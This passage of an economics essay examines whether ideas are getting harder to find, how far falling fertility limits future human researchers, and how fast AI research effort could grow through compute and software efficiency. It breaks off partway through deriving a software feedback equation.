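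Most of the estimated fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research declined, which slightly raised researchers' average ability. Separately, Ufuk Akcigit, Jeremy Pearce and Marta Prato found that the average IQ of new PhD students in Denmark dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002.

If Ekerdt and Wu are right, tripling the share of workers in research increased the total ability applied to it by only about 50%. As a rough average, each doubling of the share reduced ability per researcher by a third, so it added about 30% to effective research labour instead of 100%. Doubling the number of researchers through population growth does not reduce ability per researcher, because a population twice as large has twice as many people at every level of ability.

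Dividing spending by wages should correct for some of this effect, but Bloom and colleagues use the average graduate's wage. If expanding the colleges also lowered the average graduate's ability, that wage rose more slowly than the wage for a fixed level of ability, and the calculation overstates the growth of effort. They acknowledge this possibility and report similar results when they divide by GDP per person instead.

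Dilution stops when the share of workers in research stops rising, but the effect of β continues for as long as technology advances. Ekerdt and Wu find that separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which adds half a percentage point a year in one standard model.

Their exact figures depend on strong assumptions. The survey began in the 1990s, so the estimate for 1960 is an extrapolation that assumes ability follows a particular statistical distribution. They also assume that this distribution stayed the same, which leaves out better schooling and the entry of talented women and minorities whom laboratories once turned away. Earnings are also an imperfect guide to research ability, since the most valuable ideas often benefit people other than the researcher's employer.

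### Percentages or absolute gains

Some economists question whether the decline is good evidence about ideas. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark, and adds that it would be no surprise if innovations mattered less to people who are already much richer. Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that total factor productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, in which case it is normal for percentage growth to slow.

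Measuring technological progress in absolute amounts instead of percentages makes the decline in research productivity smaller but does not remove it. At 1.5% a year, American technology tripled over the roughly 73 years that the national figures cover, so a 1% improvement at the end was three times as large in absolute terms as a 1% improvement at the beginning. This reduces the 41-fold fall to about 14-fold. Technology may have grown by steady amounts, but each took far more research to produce by the end of the period. Drug approvals, which are counts rather than percentages, show the same pattern.

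Research productivity in chips fell if measured by percentage growth in transistors per chip, but rose if measured by the number of transistors added. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort added more than 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Percentages are still the better measure of what matters for living standards, which did not rise three-million-fold. But in a field where β is below 1, "harder to find" is a misleading description of research that adds more each year in absolute terms.

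### Whether firms find fewer ideas or gain less from them

Another objection, from Fort and colleagues, is that Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from economic growth, so anything that weakens the link between ideas and growth looks like a failure of research. Fort and colleagues count patents instead.

They found that patents per dollar of research rose for American firms as a whole but fell among companies listed on the stock market, as in earlier studies. A firm that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. These figures adjust spending for consumer prices, which have risen more slowly than wages, so they probably overstate the growth of research effort and understate the rise in patents per researcher.

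By one measure, the link between firms' patents and their growth strengthened. In the late 1970s, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster over five years at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The growth that patents do not explain fell, especially after the early 2000s, and Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less from one another's ideas than they used to.

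American courts strengthened the rights of patent holders in the 1980s and later allowed many more software patents, which gave firms reasons to patent more even if they weren't inventing more. Fort and colleagues argue that if firms were patenting weaker ideas, patents would have become worse at predicting growth, but they find no such decline. They also find more citations and more breakthrough patents per research dollar. But these are correlations, and a growing firm may patent more because it has more money for patent lawyers.

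More patents per dollar do not necessarily contradict Bloom and colleagues, because a steady flow of new ideas adds a smaller percentage to the stock of ideas as that stock grows. Fort and colleagues accept that their firm-level results show a larger flow of patents, not faster percentage growth, but they also find that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose over the period.

Competition between firms may explain why growth is slow even though research is productive for the companies that do it. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found that the returns American manufacturers earn on research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. They conclude that the results of research must also have become obsolete faster, and they find evidence that technological rivalry rose sharply. A discovery can be very profitable for one company while mainly replacing a rival's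 recent product, so the economy gains much less than the company does. Bloom and colleagues mention the related possibility that established firms now do more research to defend their market position.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If that is the constraint, hiring more researchers would not remove it. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises the same doubt about adding AI researchers.

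### Evidence from citations

Researchers can use citation networks to study knowledge without data on sales or productivity. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) examined 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a paper as disruptive if later work cited it without also citing the papers it built on, which suggests that it had replaced them. Average disruptiveness fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. The average fell because the number of other papers grew.

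The size of that fall is disputed. Vincent Holst and colleagues showed in 2024 that papers with no recorded references automatically get the highest possible score. Such papers are more common in the older data, often because the database is incomplete, and Holst's team found that removing them eliminates most of the decline. Park and his co-authors replied that a decline remains after they adjust for the problem.

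Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied how citation patterns vary with the size of a scientific field, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In larger fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become central. Chu and Evans suggest that when readers face too many papers, they fall back on work that everyone knows. If so, expanding a field can slow the spread of new ideas even when the new researchers are as able as the existing ones and duplicate no one's work.

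This is also one way scientific institutions could have become worse at choosing research. Critics of public funding add that committees prefer safe projects. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found in 2011 that biologists whose funder tolerated early failure and supported them for longer produced many more highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary government grants. This shows that how funders choose and support research matters, but not that they have become steadily worse at it. Grant committees' choices also cannot explain the declining returns to chip research, where companies chose most of the projects and had a clear target.

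### How uncertain the decline is

Several of these corrections can go into the same calculation. The table gives the value of β implied by the 41-fold fall after removing the part due to each alternative cause. The last column gives the steady growth rate of technology if research effort rises by 1% a year, about as fast as the world's population has recently grown.

| Assumption | Remaining fall since the 1930s | β | Steady growth of technology per year |
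|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (λ = 1) | 41-fold | 3.4 | 0.29% |
| Some duplication (λ = 0.75) | 19-fold | 2.7 | 0.28% |
| Heavy duplication (λ = 0.5) | 8.5-fold | 2.0 | 0.25% |
| Researchers' average ability halved (λ = 1) | 21-fold | 2.8 | 0.36% |

As in the earlier worked example, the choice of λ hardly affects the growth forecast, but a fall in researchers' ability affects it more. Ekerdt and Wu's factor of 1.85 would raise the 0.29% in the first row to 0.54%. Their correction is larger than the one in the table, probably because they count researchers instead of dividing spending by wages. The number of researchers grew more slowly than Bloom's measure of effort, so the same loss of ability cancels out more of its growth.

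The evidence from patents is harder to convert into a value of β. If the problem is that new ideas now add less to growth, laboratories may be as productive as ever, and better competition policy or a faster spread of technology might restore growth without more researchers. Even in that case, past growth required rising research effort, because the economy needed many more ideas to grow at the same rate. A constant number of researchers can sustain constant percentage growth only if β is zero. Among the products and industries that Bloom and colleagues measured, β was close to zero for chips and may have been zero for cotton, but it was not zero for the economy as a whole.

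## How many more doublings the human population can supply

World population will probably grow by no more than about a quarter before it starts to shrink, which is about a third of a doubling. For the number of human researchers to keep doubling, nearly all the growth would have to come from a larger share of people doing research.

### When the population will peak

In its current flagship projections, *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% chance that the peak will come this century. A decade earlier, it put that chance at about 30% and expected about 700 million more people in 2100 than it does now.

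The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Worldwide it was 2.25 in 2024, down from 3.31 in 1990. Where few children die, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that. Population keeps growing for now because the large generations of past decades are having children of their own. The United Nations attributes 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this population momentum. By 2026, 64 countries and territories had passed their peak population, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

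In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) expect a much earlier and lower peak of about 9 billion people around 2056. They estimate that world fertility in 2026 is at most 2.19 children per woman, just under the 2.20 they think is needed to replace the population, given higher child mortality in poor countries. The UN's figure for the same year is 2.23. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports that the two economists warn that the error in the statistics may be larger than this difference.

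Recent birth counts are better evidence for an early peak. People in 37 countries had about 1.65 million (9.3%) fewer babies than the UN had projected (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). The steepest declines are no longer in rich countries. Fertility was about 0.87 births per woman in Thailand in 2025, 1.01 in Colombia and 1.35 in Iran.

Other projections extend to 2300. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from the international research institute IIASA, describes work by its demographer Samir KC. In his central scenario, fertility everywhere moves towards 1.75 children per woman. Population peaks around 2080, falls by only 2.4% by 2100, and then by another 58% to about 4.2 billion in 2300. His other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion people in 2300. Population Connection's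 *Between 2 and 26 billion?* summarises an earlier study with median projections of 11.1 billion for 2100 and 7.5 billion for 2300.

| Projection | Highest population | When | Doublings from today's 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, medium | 10.3 billion | Mid-2080s | 0.31 |
| IIASA, central | About 10.2 billion | About 2080 | 0.30 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick | About 9 billion | About 2056 | 0.12 |
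| United Nations, low fertility | 8.95 billion | 2053 | 0.11 |

The UN and its critics disagree by about 30 years on when the population will peak and by 1.3 billion people on how large it will be, but this changes the supply of researchers by only a fifth of a doubling. Even the UN's larger figure overstates the supply, because much of the growth will be among old people. The UN expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2.0 billion to a peak of about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. If the number of men grows similarly, the age group that most new researchers come from will grow by about 10%, or 0.14 doublings.

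What happens after the peak matters more. Kuruc (2026) points out in *Low Fertility and Population Decline* that if fertility stays below replacement, each generation is smaller than the last. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as its parents' (1.5 divided by 2.1). With 30 years between generations and no change in lifespans, the population shrinks by 1.1% a year and halves every 62 years.

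### How far the share of researchers can rise

The world had about 12 million full-time researchers in 2023 and has about 3.6 billion workers. If every worker became a researcher, the number of researchers would rise 300-fold, which is 8.2 doublings. The practical limit is much lower, because people are also needed to grow food and look after children.

The table shows four possible limits, with population held at its 2023 level. The last column compares the eventual level of technology with the level if research effort had stayed constant. It uses λ/β = 1/3.2, as in the first worked example of steady growth.

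| Limit | Researchers | Doublings left | Time at 16 years each | Technology eventually higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world matches Europe and Northern America | 35 million | 1.6 | 25 years | 1.4 |
| The whole world matches Denmark | 71 million | 2.6 | 41 years | 1.7 |
| One worker in twenty | 180 million | 3.9 | 63 years | 2.3 |
| Every worker | 3.6 billion | 8.2 | 132 years | 5.9 |

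Some countries have already reached the rates in the first two rows. One worker in twenty would be about two and a half times Denmark's rate, and no country has shown that this is possible. The number of doublings left is already falling. In about 2019, when the world had roughly 10 million researchers, it was still 4.2 doublings, or 67 years, away from one worker in twenty, and 8.5 doublings away from having every worker do research.

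These doublings may also be worth less than they appear. Ekerdt and Wu's estimates imply that each past doubling of the American research share added only about 30% to effective research labour, because newcomers were less suited to research. If that continued, 3.9 doublings of headcount would yield about 1.5 doublings of effective labour. But their estimates also imply that each effective doubling is worth more, so the loss would be smaller than this comparison suggests. It would be smaller still if the newcomers were talented people who had never had the chance to do research.

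### Women, poorer children, India and Africa

Women make up 31.4% of the world's researchers. If as many women as men did research and the number of men stayed the same, the total would rise by 37%, or nearly half a doubling.

In the United States, family income makes an even larger difference. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and their colleagues found in 2019 that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes. Early school results explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. The researchers calculated that the US would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from well-off families. That would be two doublings, although some of the gap may reflect differences in interests or ability that better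 opportunities would not remove.

Central and Southern Asia, the region that includes India, has 353 researchers per million people, and sub-Saharan Africa has 88. The two regions together have about 3.3 billion people. If both reached Eastern and South-Eastern Asia's rate of 2,100 per million, the world would have about 6 million more researchers, which is 0.6 of a doubling.

Without such a change, future population growth will add very few researchers. Africa's share of the world's population is likely to rise from 19% in 2025 to 26% in 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). At sub-Saharan Africa's present ratio of researchers to population, another billion people there would include only 88,000 researchers, less than 1% of the current world total. The United Nations projects that the countries whose populations had peaked by 2024, including China, Germany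 and Japan, will together lose 14% of their people over thirty years. China alone has about a quarter of the world's researchers.

If researchers retired at 75 instead of 67, a career that starts at 27 would last 48 years instead of 40, which would add about a quarter of a doubling to the number of researchers. But researchers start later than they used to, and older researchers may be less inventive.

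Migration can take people to places with laboratories and money for research, even though it doesn't change the world's population. Ruchir Agarwal and his colleagues estimated in 2023 that helping top foreign students with the cost of moving abroad could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by 42%. Urbanisation could also help. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that cities can keep growing while the total population falls, which would delay the slowdown if city dwellers produce more ideas.

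If as many women as men were researchers, the poorer regions matched East Asia's research rate, and careers were longer, the number of researchers would double about 1.3 times. These doublings don't add to the limits in the table, because the three changes are some of the ways the world could reach Denmark's rate.

### Whether unused talent matters more than births

In the blog post *Will fewer kids mean fewer scientists*, the economist John Quiggin argues that billions of young people, especially girls, don't get the education they would need to realise their potential. He thinks that worries about falling birth rates miss this waste of talent. He then asks whether a world of one billion people could support as many researchers as there are today.

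He answers that it easily could. About 1.5 million people have profiles on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, and he guesses that they are at least half of all active researchers. That would mean at most 3 million researchers, or 0.3% of a billion people. Including technicians and assistants might raise the figure to 1%. If 40% of young people attended university, as in rich countries, only one student in forty would need to take a science degree to reach that share. He adds that a smaller finance industry would free talented people for science.

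Quiggin's count of researchers is a quarter of the figure implied by UNESCO's data, which include engineers in companies. To supply 12 million researchers, a population of one billion would need 1.2% of its people to do research, about 40% above Denmark's current rate. That is harder than he suggests but still imaginable.

His argument shows that a much smaller population could maintain the present number of researchers, but not that it could maintain the present rate of growth. Jones stresses, however, that a small population is very different from a shrinking one. A constant population of a billion would keep raising living standards without limit, though more and more slowly.

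In *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, Kenny (2023) of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, is less optimistic about growth but recommends much the same remedy. The title comes from the economist Julian Simon, who called human talent the "ultimate resource" and thought rising wages showed that people were becoming scarcer even as their numbers grew.

In Kenny's model, population and education both drive technological progress at first. Then richer and better-educated parents have fewer children, and education becomes the main source of new innovators. Eventually education also brings diminishing returns, as the burden of knowledge grows. He argues that the world has little growth left in either, with population close to its peak and education levelling off in rich countries. He also thinks societies have become less tolerant of risk, and that people increasingly want better services,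 which are harder to improve than manufactured goods.

To prolong rapid progress, Kenny calls for "radically reduced discrimination in the global opportunity to innovate". He still expects growth in living standards to slow eventually, and sees no reason to panic about it.

Kenny and Quiggin disagree more about what unused talent has to achieve than about the talent itself. Unused talent probably offers more doublings than any plausible rise in births this century, because a child born now will not do research for about 25 years and the population peak is only a few decades away. But once everyone who is able and wants to do research has the chance, unused talent cannot supply any more growth.

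### Growing, constant and shrinking research effort

The idea production function gives three very different futures, depending on whether research effort grows, stays constant or shrinks. If technology now grows at a rate of g₀, the function becomes

growth rate of A = g₀ · (S/S₀)^λ · (A/A₀)^(−β)

where S₀ and A₀ are today's effort and technology. If effort grows as fast as the steady-growth formula requires, growth stays at g₀. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, growth of 1% a year requires effort to grow by 3.1% a year, doubling about every 22 years. The 3.9 doublings before one worker in twenty does research would then last about 87 years.

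If effort stays constant, the first ratio is always 1. The solution is easiest to see by following (A/A₀)^β instead of A. Its percentage growth rate is β times that of A, and A's growth rate is g₀ divided by this same quantity. So (A/A₀)^β rises by the same amount, βg₀, every year:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

With g₀ = 1% and β = 3.1, technology rises by 58% in a century, compared with 172% if growth had stayed at 1%. Technology takes 244 years to double, and about 2,100 more to double again.

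If effort shrinks by η (eta) a year, the yearly additions to (A/A₀)^β shrink as well:

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + (βg₀/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

As time passes, the term e^(−ληt) goes to zero, so technology approaches a ceiling:

highest A / A(0) = (1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

If λ = 1, β = 3, research effort shrinks by 1% a year and technology initially grows by 1% a year, then technology can never exceed the cube root of 4 times today's level, an increase of about 59%. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year forever does only as much research in total as today's workforce would do in 100 years, so technology never advances further than it would in a century of constant effort.

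The next table uses β = 3.1 for all three paths, which changes the ceiling only slightly.

| Research effort | Rise in technology after 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3.1% a year | 65% | 172% | 639% | No limit |
| Stays constant | 35% | 58% | 89% | No limit, but ever slower |
| Shrinks by 1% a year | 29% | 42% | 52% | 58% |

Constant and shrinking research effort lead to similar results for the first fifty years, and by then both paths are well below steady growth. A falling population would therefore be hard to recognise as the cause of slow growth until long after the fall began.

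The ceiling also depends on fertility. If a constant share of people do research and generations are 30 years apart, the same equation gives the following results.

| Children per woman | Population halves every | Highest rise in technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 114 years | 79% |
| 1.5 | 62 years | 53% |
| 1.2 | 37 years | 37% |

### An empty planet and policy that comes too late

Jones derived this ceiling and named the outcome the "Empty Planet result", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In this outcome, living standards stop rising while the population gradually disappears. Growth models usually assume a constant or growing population, and Jones showed how much their conclusions depend on that assumption.

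If the population shrinks by 1% a year and initial growth is 1%, he finds that income per person levels off at 60–90% above today's. The range comes from two sets of estimates for λ and β. He says technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling, but those figures correspond to a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. For a 1% decline, his equations give 49 to 73 years.

If the population shrinks by 1% a year, income reaches a ceiling even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0). The ceiling is then about 2.7 times today's income, which is higher than if ideas do get harder to find.

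Jones then lets people choose how many children to have. A child may grow up to have ideas that benefit everyone, but parents don't take most of that benefit into account, so they can have fewer children than would be best for society. A government that corrected this early enough could move the world to what Jones calls an "Expanding Cosmos", in which population and living standards keep growing.

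If the government waits too long to act, even the best policy may leave the population shrinking. Additional people raise growth in proportion to S^λ · A^(−β). During a long population decline, S falls while A still rises a little, so each additional child adds less to growth and the case for encouraging births weakens.

In the earlier example, after a century of 1% annual decline, the research workforce is 37% of its original size and technology grows by about 0.12% a year. To bring growth back to 1%, the world would need eight times as many researchers as it then had, or three doublings. Research effort would then have to keep growing to maintain that rate.

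Policies to raise birth rates will also have less effect if they start late. According to the United Nations, by the late 2030s half the women in countries whose populations have already peaked will be too old to have children naturally. The number of women of childbearing age in these countries will fall by a third between 2024 and 2054, so the same rise in births per woman will produce fewer babies.

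Jones's main results assume that population shrinks forever at a steady rate and that the number of people producing ideas shrinks with it, though he does not predict an empty planet. A rising share of workers in research could offset a falling population for a long time. If population fell by 1% a year, the share would have to double only every 69 years to keep the number of researchers constant. At that pace, it would take about 270 years to rise from today's level to one worker in twenty. Growth would slow during that time, as it does on the constant-effort path, but knowledge would not approach a ceiling until the share stopped rising.

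### Whether fertility will recover

The UN assumes that fertility will rise slightly in countries where women now average fewer than two children. It may rise more than that. Jones mentions a suggestion by James Feyrer, Bruce Sacerdote and Ariel Stern that birth rates could recover as women's position in society improves. Groups that have many children could also become a larger part of the population. Ultra-Orthodox families in Israel, for example, have averaged more than seven children in recent decades. But such groups could reverse the decline only if their children and grandchildren also kept having large families.

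Fertility has so far shown little sign of recovering. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, looked at how many children women had over their whole lives, which avoids temporary changes from people having children earlier or later. Wherever that number has fallen low, it has not risen again. Government incentives can change annual birth rates considerably without much effect on lifetime births.

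*The Downside of Fertility* (Goldin, 2025) also finds that birth rates have seldom risen in recent history, and that most of the increases followed wars or economic slumps. Births jumped in Romania when its dictator suddenly banned abortion in the 1960s, but such jumps rarely lasted. For the 24 countries whose populations have peaked and whose fertility is below 1.4 births per woman, the United Nations puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within thirty years at 0.1%.

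Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect births to rebound only slightly, as women who postponed having children have them later. They find that none of the usual explanations for the fall in births, such as housing costs or education, fits the worldwide pattern. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) conjectures that the cause is modern life itself, which makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Without an established cause, nobody can be confident that the decline is permanent. A slow recovery would still come too late to add many researchers before the population peaks.

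### Whether fewer people could be more productive

Some economists think falling birth rates may be good for living standards. The Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) summarises work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, who found that lower birth rates have raised output per worker. *Experts*, a post by Nater (2026) for the campaign group Population Connection, describes similar arguments by the demographers Guillaume Marois and Wolfgang Lutz and the economist Adair Turner.

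These findings are compatible with Jones's. Acemoglu and his colleagues compare local labour markets in the United States. A place with few births can still use ideas from everywhere else, so these comparisons miss most of the loss when fewer births reduce the world's stock of ideas. That loss also takes decades to appear, since constant and shrinking effort give similar results at first.

When the number of workers falls, each can have more land and machinery, but this is unlikely to sustain growth. Jones explains that population decline can keep raising machinery per worker only if the population shrinks faster than machines wear out. Each year, populations shrink by perhaps 1%, while machines lose 3–5% of their value.

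Better education could do more. IIASA's *human capital growth persists with upcoming population decline* describes a measure that weights the working-age population by the quantity and quality of its schooling. As the title indicates, this total can keep rising after the population starts to fall. But it measures general productive capacity, not the number of people able to do original research, and schooling cannot keep improving indefinitely.

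Research productivity could also rise, through better funding, better instruments or a way around the growing burden of knowledge. In the production function, when λ = 1, permanently doubling every researcher's effectiveness has the same effect as one more doubling of research effort. With β = 3.1, it eventually raises technology by 25%. To keep technology growing by 1% a year with a constant number of researchers, their effectiveness would have to rise by 3.1% a year indefinitely. Reforms of grants or universities are unlikely to achieve that, though AI systems that do research conceivably could.

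People can achieve moderately more if β is lower than the usual estimates. With β = 1.5, a century of constant effort raises technology by 84% instead of 58%. If effort shrinks by 1% a year, the ceiling on the total gain also rises to 84%.

### What human numbers can sustain without productivity gains

If "without productivity gains" means that output per researcher doesn't rise, research can keep expanding for some time. The number of researchers could double 2.6 more times if the whole world matched Denmark's share of researchers in the workforce, or 3.9 times if one worker in twenty did research. If research effort grew at the rate needed for 1% technological growth, these doublings would take about 58 and 87 years. The lower limit is better supported because Denmark has reached it. After that, growth would slow even if the population stayed constant, and would eventually fade out if the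 population kept shrinking.

The prospects are much worse if the phrase means no gains in the wider economy. Moving workers into research would directly reduce other output by a modest amount. Raising researchers' share of the workforce from one in 300 to one in 20 would take about 5% of workers away from other jobs, so the economy would produce roughly 5% less of everything else.

Preparing people to do research would be the bigger obstacle. Few young people in sub-Saharan Africa are in higher education, and many families in poor countries need their children to work. Providing schools, universities and laboratories for billions more people would require farms and firms to produce much more per worker. If Europe and Northern America were the only regions that could afford to expand research, and both reached Denmark's rate, the world's total number of researchers would rise by about 41%,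 which is half a doubling, or eight years of growth at the recent pace.

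## What makes the number of AI researchers grow

The human population can supply only a few more doublings of research effort. AI systems could provide more without any additional births or schooling. How many of them can work at once depends on compute, the computing capacity available to run them, and on how efficiently their software uses it:

AI research effort = compute used for research × software efficiency

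AI research effort is the research labour of AI systems, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. It depends on the number of chips and on software efficiency, which doubles when a new model can do the same research on half as many chips. The doublings of these two factors add up, as they do for population and the share of people in research.

### Chips and electricity instead of food and schooling

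AI systems need inputs that roughly correspond to the food, health care and energy that let the human population grow.

| Requirement | Human researchers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| New workers | Births, and children who survive | Chips from factories |
| Upkeep | Food and fuel | Electricity |
| Skill | Schooling for each person | One training run for all copies of a model |
| Money | Salaries and laboratories | Investment in chips and data centres |
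| Time to add one more | About 27 years | As long as it takes to start a copy on a free chip |

AI researchers differ most clearly from human researchers in how their skill spreads. A trained model is a computer file, so it is nonrival, like an idea, and any number of data centres can run it at once. Only the chips and electricity are rival. When a company trains a better model, it can replace every copy of the old one within days, whereas a better way of teaching chemistry takes a generation to reach most working chemists. A company can also move chips from customer service to research within a day.

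Wealth also affects the number of AI researchers differently from the number of human researchers. Richer parents had fewer children, but companies that earn more from AI have so far bought more chips. Better technology therefore leads to more researchers again, as it did before the demographic transition, but only while investors expect to profit.

A thousand copies of one model can add less to research than a thousand different people would, because the copies share the same blind spots and may all try the same approach.

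### Where the 25-fold estimate comes from

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI research effort matches human research effort, it will grow by at least 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They multiply two trends from early 2025:

2.5 (compute for running AI) × 10 (efficiency) = 25

The tenfold figure for efficiency gains is based mainly on prices. When OpenAI released its model GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it charged $20 to process a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. Less than three years later, a faster model with a better score on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 per million tokens, 500 times less.

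MacAskill and Moorhouse support this figure with a rough rule that doubling "effective" training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. Effective training compute is the physical compute used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Physical compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute was growing about 13.5-fold a year. The trend in physical compute is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

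The estimate of 25-fold growth assumes that AI systems will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, and that the trends will continue until they can. It also assumes that developers will use every gain in efficiency to run more copies of equally capable models, and that research will keep its share of the compute.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the result is probably too low. Developers could run fewer but more capable models, and a few brilliant researchers may achieve more than many average ones. The calculation also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. The AI company Anthropic informally estimated that these added another threefold gain a year, which would raise the total to 75-fold.

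It may also be too high. Prices also fall when chips improve or competition cuts profits, so a tenfold fall in price does not require a tenfold gain in software efficiency. Better chips may count twice, as additional compute and as a lower price. Part of the gain also came from increasingly large training runs, and would stop if those runs stopped growing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, later found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology. A tenfold annual fall is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but the range covers prices for passing particular tests, and the price of useful research may fall at a different rate.

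MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe AI research effort as growing at least 600 times as fast as human effort, because they divide 2,400% annual growth by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI effort that grows 25-fold a year doubles about every 2.6 months, while human effort doubles every 17.5 years.

Even such fast growth has little effect while AI does a small part of the research. If AI effort starts at 1% of human effort and grows 25-fold a year, it reaches about a quarter of human effort after one year, matches it after 17 months, and is about six times as large after two years.

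MacAskill and Moorhouse do not expect all the current trends to last. They set out four ten-year scenarios, two starting in 2025 and two starting when AI matches human research effort.

| Scenario | Growth of AI research effort per year | Increase over ten years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2025, without software feedback | 12-fold | 100 billion-fold | 37 |
| From 2025, with software feedback | 50-fold | 100 million billion-fold | 56 |
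| From parity, conservative | 5-fold | 10 million-fold | 23 |
| From parity, aggressive | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold | 47 |

In the conservative case, training runs stop growing, but each year compute for running AI doubles and algorithms improve 2.5-fold. AI research effort still doubles 23 times in a decade, whereas the number of human researchers can double only about four more times before one worker in twenty does research. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a 600-fold increase, or about nine doublings, would be enough for a century of technological progress in ten years. Their calculation assumes that only a shortage of thinking limits progress, though research also needs experiments and equipment.

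### What happened to compute in 2026

The compute half of the estimate has held up well. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy chips. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between generations of chips, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

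The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Agent capacity doubled about every five and a half months. New chips run agents better than their raw speed suggests, partly because they have more and faster memory. Epoch AI expects growth in agent capacity to slow.

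The 4.6-fold figure replaces the 2.5 in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, not the whole 25. It comes from chip sales and chip performance, so it leaves out gains from more efficient models. Multiplying it by their tenfold efficiency gain, to get 46-fold growth, would count some of the chip improvement twice, because better chips are one of the reasons prices fell.

Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* how many agents this hardware could support. They start with expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because this component limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert the memory into a number of chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. Running day and night, agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With cheaper models,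 the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

The world has about 12 million human researchers, so 2% to 9% of the most capable agents' hours would equal all the hours that people spend on research. The agents' contribution could still be larger or smaller than people's, because agents can work much faster but the quality of their work varies.

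Agents already do some research. In August 2026, 25% of new mathematics papers on arXiv acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In 6% of papers, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial contribution. Some of the increase since April may be because mathematicians have become more willing to admit using AI.

Research use is growing even faster inside OpenAI. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures this use by valuing the work that coding agents do for the company's researchers at the prices customers pay. Doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase, so growth at this pace must soon end. A rising share of compute in research, like a rising share of people in research, can produce fast growth for a time, but neither share can exceed 100%.

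### When better software speeds up its own improvement

AI systems that do research can improve the software they run on, which increases their number. Whether this keeps going depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

The idea production function can describe this loop if A stands for software efficiency instead of the whole economy's technology. Let C be compute and suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, so that

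S = C · A

Substituting this into the production function gives

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β) = α · C^λ · A^(λ − β)

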